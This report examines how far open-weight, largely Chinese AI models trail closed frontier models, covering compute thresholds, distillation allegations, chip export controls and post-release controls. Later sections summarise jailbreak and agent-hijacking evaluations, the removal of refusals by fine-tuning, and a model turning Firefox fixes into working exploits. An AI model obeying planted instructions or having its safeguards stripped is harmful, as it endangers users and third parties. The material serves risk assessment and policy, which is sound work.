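In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months described how open models had caught up with earlier, weaker systems, and AISI warned that the estimate did not predict how long open models would take to match these jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave a partial answer in December. It reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new, better-defended ranges as Claude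 Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026. That is a lag of four or five months, so the jumps did not extend the closed models' lead by much.

A backward-looking average can also miss the longest lags, because it includes only those that have ended. In the 2025 WeirdML analysis, no open model had matched o1-preview after 11 months. An average of completed catch-ups would have left out that case, making the typical lag look shorter.

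The gap is usually measured from a closed model's release, but the company has had the model for longer than that. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. On that assumption, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the public release of Fable 5 and about 289 days behind when Anthropic first had a model of that strength. Some of the strongest models are never released to the public, and Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge that they can compare open models only with released closed models.

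The public lag is the useful measure for customers, who cannot buy unreleased models. A government that wants to know how far ahead OpenAI or Anthropic is, including their unreleased models, should add several months to it.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks. A closed laboratory starts each era by releasing a new kind of model, and the others work out how to copy it. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which started the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the agent era. They say the time to catch up has halved with each era.

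This is a sensible way to avoid judging a 2026 model by 2023 tests, but three eras make a very short series, and the authors chose where each one began. They acknowledge that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own agent benchmarks. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so by that measure the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, well short of halving. The comparison also covers only the first model of each era, and OpenAI had already released o3 by the time open models matched o1-preview.

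The chart by yaroslavvb also shows a clear fall in the lag, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months for recent models, but V3's lag was the longest on record. Raschka's series shows little trend. It begins in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, followed by 130, 95 and 64 days for the leading open models.

The lag on hacking shrank for a while. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Epoch AI's separate cyber index shows a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the best open model, GLM-5.3, at the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count those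 months back from October. If so, GLM-5.3 was only about five months behind when Z.ai published its weights at the end of August, which is close to AISI's result.

CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind overall in April and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in June. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the tests, because the second assessment didn't cover abstract reasoning, one of V4-Pro's weakest subjects.

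Other measures do not show the gap narrowing. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, although the difference is well within the uncertainty of the earlier figure, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests.

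These results show no consistent trend in how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones. The lag has shortened since late 2024 on the Artificial Analysis index, and it shortened on British hacking tests between 2025 and mid-2026. It has been roughly constant on Epoch's general index, and it was growing on private benchmarks until at least the spring of 2026. For most purposes, it is reasonable to assume a lag of about three months on familiar public tests and six months or more on private tests and long tasks.

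### Open models and Chinese models

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Raschka and Epoch AI compare open models with closed ones. In 2026 the two comparisons gave nearly the same result, because the best Chinese models were open. In Epoch's scores from that spring, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which outsiders could use only through an API, scored 149.1, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6. Limiting the comparison of 17 benchmarks to Chinese open models also barely changed the result as far back as July 2024. Before that, the lag was clearly longer for Chinese open models alone, because Llama was left out.

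American open models are further behind. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open model, was 93 days behind, so Ergo trailed it by about three months. An organisation that cannot or will not use Chinese models therefore has to accept a lag of about six months instead of three.

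American officials usually thought about how far behind China was, rather than how far behind open models were. According to Axios, politicians and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 made the upper end of that range hard to defend, but CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 was still within it. Raschka's figures don't directly measure China's lag, because he counts up to the day a model's weights are released. Moonshot had already been selling K3 for eleven days by then, so its ability lagged by 84 days rather than the 95 he counts.

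If Chinese companies began keeping their best models closed, as Meta and Alibaba have done at various times, open models would fall further behind the leading closed models even if Chinese models did not.

### A frontier that moves every few months

Near-frontier models don't meet the British definition of 2023, but they keep reaching levels that met it shortly before. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, was the first publicly available model to score 337 or more, which made it frontier AI by any definition. Nine weeks later, anyone could download a model with that score, but by then the British definition required a higher one.

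A constant lag is misleading because the frontier rises quickly. The best closed model in Epoch's May data was GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, which scored about 159. By late October, the leading models scored above 166. The frontier had risen in six months by about as much as the whole gap between open and closed models, so open models could improve by that amount and be no closer to the leaders.

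Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI by dangerous abilities, so under their definition a model's level of ability matters more than its distance from the leader. Although GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, Epoch's list includes a report that it could still turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

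A government could keep the ranking and widen it to include, for example, every model less than six months behind the best. It would then have to specify which test it would use to measure the gap, because V4-Pro would have been within that limit on the Artificial Analysis index but outside it by CAISI's measurements.

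## Does training compute still identify the developers that matter?

Test scores are available only after a developer has built a model, and rankings vary by test. Regulators wanted a measure they could check earlier, and several chose training compute, which a company knows in advance and few can afford in large amounts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that compute predicted ability fairly well. Researchers had found "scaling laws", by which a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its developer adds compute and data. A regulator could therefore roughly estimate how capable a planned model would be and exempt smaller developers.

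Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

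### Estimating a model's training compute

Outsiders can estimate the compute behind a model's pre-training if they know its size and how much text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

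Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimates for that model and DeepSeek-V3 are:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama is well above the European line and V3 is well below it, although DeepSeek published V3 five months later. Neither comes near 10²⁶.

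The table adds five Chinese models from 2025 and 2026. The figures for Kimi K2 use inputs from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for the V4 models use inputs from DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The inputs for Kimi K3 and for LongCat 2.0, made by the food-delivery company Meituan, come from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026).

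| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
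| LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | about 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used for K3, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham borrowed LongCat's figure. Their own total is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵. Even if the borrowed figure is wrong, K3's training compute is probably above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and almost certainly below 10²⁶. K3 would have crossed that threshold at 16 trillion tokens, barely more than Moonshot had used for K2 a year earlier. To reach 10²⁶, it would have needed 160 trillion tokens, more than half of the world's whole stock of text, which one estimate cited by Caputo puts at 300 trillion.

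Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether V4-Pro is above or below the European threshold. The formula puts it 3 percent below, but leaves out some of the computation, such as sending tokens to the right experts, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham treat its estimates as accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The formula also covers only pre-training, while the EU Act counts all the compute used in training.

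Llama used more compute than any other model in the table, but K3 and V4-Pro are far more capable. Several things have weakened the link between compute and capability.

### Better algorithms

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the main argument that training compute still identifies important developers. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford to reach any given level of ability, which the paper calls the access effect. But each developer also gets a better model from the compute it has, which the paper calls the performance effect. This includes companies with very large budgets, so they can still be the first to reach a new level. The paper concludes that governments should give special attention to the largest spenders, and should use the time before others catch up to prepare for dangerous abilities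 becoming widespread.

The Chinese models illustrate the access effect. By Moonshot's figures, K3's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 took about a year, slightly faster than the annual halving the British government cited in 2023. The mixture-of-experts design also saves a lot of compute. If Meituan had trained all 1.6 trillion of LongCat's parameters on every token, the run would have taken about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times as much as it did. This comparison overstates the saving, because a model that used all those parameters would presumably be better, but it explains how an enormous model can fall far below an American threshold.

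Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold over time. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 and halved each year would now be about 1.25 × 10²⁵, close to the European threshold. K3's training compute is probably above 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP and V4-Pro's slightly below it. Neither the American order nor SB 53 used such a formula to set its threshold.

Efficiency gains do not necessarily favour companies with less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some inventions, including the transformer (the basic design of modern language models), save more compute the larger the training run. Testing whether a new method works at scale also takes a lot of compute. When a Chinese company publishes an improvement, OpenAI and Anthropic can use it too.

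### Thinking for longer

R1 had already shown that a model can get better results by using more compute when it answers. DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter of the pre-training compute of its V4-Pro. DeepSeek found that Flash reasoned about as well as Pro when given a larger thinking budget, though it knew fewer facts and did worse on the most complex agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools.

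At the end of July, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same size and design but more post-training. According to DeepSeek, it substantially outperformed the preview version of V4-Pro on several agent and coding tests. Even if the additional training had used as much compute as the original pre-training, the total would have been half the EU's training-compute threshold.

A threshold could not easily include the compute a model uses to answer, because the amount varies from one question to the next. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it, rather than the developer, decides how much compute it can use for each answer.

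By 2025, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, and reasoning models had become the more promising route. Caputo worried that year that this shift would undermine most of the rules then in force or in draft. If it continued, he expected many more companies to produce frontier models, so regulators could no longer monitor only a few big ones. He also doubted that the EU Act's wording on compute used for training could cover compute used for reasoning.

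Moonshot drew nearly the opposite lesson a year later. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argued in its K3 report that open developers had improved reasoning and reinforcement learning quickly but had mostly stayed at around a trillion parameters. It expected the gap with the best closed models to keep growing unless open developers also scaled up pre-training. Moonshot acted on this, and by the estimates above K3 took about seven times as much compute as K2. Pre-training is no longer the only way to improve a model, but Moonshot, which had the strongest open model in July 2026, still considered it worth the money.

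### What distillation costs

Distillation is the most awkward case for a compute threshold, because the student model benefits from compute that somebody else paid for and needs little more of its own. DeepSeek trained its six small R1 models on examples totalling around 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's count. One pass through that data with a 32-billion-parameter model takes less than 10²¹ FLOP, under a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The table gives percentage scores for R1 and the four students based on Alibaba's Qwen on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

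| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on the other two tests. Distillation transfers some skills with very little compute, but it works less well as the student gets smaller. Alibaba had also already done the most compute-intensive step, pre-training the Qwen models.

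### The allegations against Chinese developers

In that case DeepSeek was copying its own model. American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying models that belong to others. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gave much more detail. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers went through resellers, who spread the requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

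The three alleged campaigns differed greatly in size. The token counts below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
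| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek made the most unusual requests. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which would give DeepSeek material for training a reasoning model. In others, it had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff. Only Anthropic can see most of this evidence. It also competes with all three companies and has long supported restrictions on selling chips to China. Still, the accusations are specific, and Anthropic said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

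None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek's nearest thing to an answer is its 2025 statement that any OpenAI outputs in V3's training data had come from ordinary web pages.

Six days after Moonshot announced K3, the US government also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build it. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the accusation on 22 July 2026, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

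The ministry was right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use on their own models. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling. Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, however, whereas Anthropic alleges fraud and a breach of its terms.

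### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic argued that the rapid progress of the Chinese companies depended "in significant part" on what they had taken from American models. Epoch AI tried to estimate the size of this effect by examining whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute, but found the evidence patchy.

On MATH, distilling R1 into the Qwen models raised scores as much as increasing pre-training compute by several orders of magnitude. On GPQA, the gain was equivalent to only a severalfold increase. Gains on a single test can mislead, so Epoch also looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which Epoch assumes was distilled from it, in only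 about 56 percent of comparisons, though GPT-5-mini did quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Epoch tentatively guessed that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

It probably explains less than that for some companies. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude came to about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it had used to train the small R1 models and a tiny fraction of V4-Pro's 33 trillion. MiniMax's total was much larger, at 130 billion tokens, and Lambert thought that about 100 billion could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he also argued that a company cannot get strong reasoning across many tasks from copied answers alone, because the model has to learn by its own trial and error. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and only those with its own models.

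The timing casts doubt on Kratsios's claim about K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, any outputs it collected from Fable could have influenced only the last five weeks of work on K3, when pre-training was very probably already over. Moonshot says that in the final stages it built nine specialised teacher models in-house and distilled them into one. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese open models improve simply by learning from American ones.

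Distillation probably helped the Chinese companies keep up without being the main reason they could. It also has a limit that matters for policy, because a company that learns from a leader's outputs has to wait for the leader's next model and can't get ahead by distillation alone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic had sold that model only to selected customers, MiniMax would have had much less to copy.

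### How short of compute are Chinese developers?

The leaders still have far more compute. Epoch AI's figures show that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI's lead over them was even larger. Neither Chinese company is as rich as Alibaba or ByteDance, so the comparison exaggerates the national gap. But the gap between the biggest data centres is also very large. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

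Chinese companies can buy domestic chips, but these are much worse for training than for answering questions. In a transcript of an investors' meeting, leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company had roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found that ratio reasonable for running a finished model, but they estimated that a single Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips when training a large one. A cluster of 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could pre-train a model like K3 in about 49 days, with a plausible range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five days.

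Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham considered technically feasible. But LongCat is well behind the leading models and seems to be an exception. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* guesses that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

The companies' behaviour suggests the shortage is real. Moonshot ran short of capacity for K3's subscribers. It then reportedly looked for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, because its next model, K4, would be significantly larger (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

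K3 shocked people who relied on this argument. About a week before the announcement, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, responded by arguing that export controls and the enormous Western investment in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

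K3 trailed the best closed models, so SemiAnalysis was not literally wrong. But many people took "too compute poor" to mean that Chinese companies would be far behind, and K3 was about three months behind at release. Compute seems to determine who reaches a new level of capability first, but to have much less influence on who reaches it a few months later.

### The chips behind Kimi K3

That reading assumes that Moonshot was short of the best chips. Kratsios also alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300s and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In February, a senior American official had similarly told reporters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips despite the American ban (ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). Saif Khan, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White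 House, took the reliance on smuggled Blackwells as a sign of how few good chips China makes.

If the allegation about K3 is true, the model is weaker evidence that clever engineering can replace chips. The estimate of its training compute would stay the same, below 10²⁶ FLOP, because the formula depends on the model and its data.

The government has not proved its case in public. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. Discussions about putting Moonshot on the department's trade blacklist were preliminary at the time. BIS appears to have announced no outcome by late November.

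In mid-November, BIS (2026) announced a regulation to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Operators now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Thailand, Indonesia and three other countries, with an exception for American-owned users. The same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre (The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

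The new rule makes the Thai allegation harder to judge. The older controls mainly covered physical shipments, so it matters whether Moonshot owned the servers, as Kratsios alleged, or only rented time on them. Renting may well have been legal in the summer of 2026.

### What a compute threshold can still do

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is still a reasonable way to identify the companies most likely to reach a new and dangerous ability first. The record of the Chinese models doesn't contradict this, because a closed model had reached the same abilities before each of them.

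The same threshold would have missed every model in the table of estimates, including the strongest open-weight model of July 2026. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would include K3 and perhaps V4-Pro, but not V4-Flash. Any threshold low enough to include V4-Flash would also include Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are older and reason less well but took more compute to train.

Epoch AI avoids a fixed compute threshold by defining a frontier model as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The cutoff therefore rises as developers use more compute, but this definition would make the problem of efficient followers worse, because models from a few rich companies could fill the list. It also requires knowing how much compute each developer used, and Moonshot has not published the figure for K3.

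The EU's approach is more flexible because the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. Compute works as a first screen, and tests cover models that fall below the threshold. Caputo expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the law's wording implies, since an office with limited staff needs some way to decide which models to look at. The office can easily test an open-weight model after release because it can download the weights, but by then it is too late to ask the developer to delay the release.

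Data-centre operators could also provide information. Under the November rule, operators that use advanced American chips must find out whether a large customer belongs to a Chinese company. This could reveal a big training run in Thailand or Indonesia that the developer had not disclosed. The rule would not have revealed LongCat, because Meituan trained it on Chinese chips.

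## What can a developer still control once the weights are public?

The 2023 proposals gave developers duties that continued after release, such as repeating risk assessments and withdrawing a model that turned out to be dangerous. A company can carry out these duties for a model on its own servers, but it can do very little about copies that other people have downloaded.

### What happens to each control

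| Control | Closed model | Someone else's copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer can back them up with filters | Present at first, but the user can remove them |
| Monitoring and filtering | The developer can screen every request | Only if whoever runs the copy chooses to |
| Banning users | The developer closes the account | A host can ban a customer, who can go elsewhere |
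| Patching | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only people who switch to the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Impossible |

As AISI explained in July 2026, monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, so nobody can apply them to every copy. The developer trains refusals into the weights, so every copy starts with them, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers down.

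Some customers prefer a model that its developer can no longer control. AISI lists as a benefit of open models that the provider cannot change or retire them, so a company can build a product on one version and rely on it staying the same. If developers could withdraw dangerous copies, they could also withdraw the harmless copies these companies rely on.

Users can also weaken safeguards without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which ordinary fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage. The original developer's safety results may therefore be weak evidence about the safety of a derivative model, even one made in good faith.

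A licence gives the developer some legal control, mainly over businesses it can find and sue. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Licence terms are even less likely to deter someone planning a crime.

A developer has full control over a model until it publishes the weights. Z.ai used its two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights to have vetted security partners test the model (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models indefinitely and require organisations to register to use them. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems, but too short for most of the world's software to become safer.

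### How good are the refusals to begin with?

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. One set of tests used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

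CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

Training an open model to resist hijacking can do lasting good, even after the developer loses control of the weights, because that resistance protects users and they will want to keep it. A user who intends harm will want to remove the model's refusals, since those protect other people from the user.

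Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", so the framing of the results calls for some caution. The results don't show that open or Chinese models must have poor safeguards. The American models included gpt-oss, whose weights are public, and CAISI's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were much more favourable. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it.

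GLM-5.2 refused far less often when requests had no stated malicious purpose. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). CAISI warned that its results covered only what people could get through clever prompting, and that users who host the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never defeated those of the Claude models tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and Claude is also protected by screening systems on Anthropic's servers. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging what an attacker would face than how well each company trained its model to refuse.

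### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that people would remove its refusals and tested what they could then do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those rates are of little use in judging a version that an attacker has altered.

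They imagined a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify the model but not build one like it from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept these versions private. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability.

OpenAI compared altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High" risk. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well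 as o3 on average. The hacking version did worse than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI also asked what the release would add to existing open models, using DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking for comparison. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They had not given the Chinese models the same extra training, so they probably overstated the difference.

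This was a serious test, and its results were evidence against the idea that gpt-oss was too dangerous to publish. It also made OpenAI's decision depend partly on what Chinese companies had already released. If gpt-oss had been the first open model at its level, the same scores would have looked more worrying.

The limits of testing before release matter more for open weights, because a company with a closed model can correct a mistaken judgement later. OpenAI's researchers tested with the best training methods they had in 2025, but the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

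### Dangerous compared with what?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some future models might be too risky to publish, because people could remove the safeguards and nobody could take the weights back. It also argued that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers supervised access.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues accepted that developers of open models cannot monitor use or take back access. Zhang lists both among five distinctive properties drawn from their work, along with wider access, more scope to customise, and the ability to run a model locally. But they argued that only the marginal risk counts, meaning the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models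 and other tools. They also wanted analysts to consider existing defences. NTIA used much the same standard when it advised against restrictions in July 2024.

The two positions are compatible in principle. If a model has a dangerous skill that attackers cannot get elsewhere, its marginal risk is high, and Kapoor and Bommasani's test would count against publishing it. In 2024 there was little evidence that any open model had such a skill, but GLM-5.3 is a much harder case.

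*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) details Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to attack users who had not yet received them. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer.

The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000, not counting preparation, and the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total. They spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without success, but did not consider this good evidence that Chrome was safe. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed a further flaw they had reported on 27 October, and the fix should make such attacks harder.

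Neither the hosting companies nor Z.ai, on its own service, blocked the work. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, but their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's. So even where Z.ai could have monitored use, it either did not notice or did not object.

A closed model had already shown a similar ability. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had produced 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security fixes. The two results use different units, so they don't show which model was better. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, 2026).

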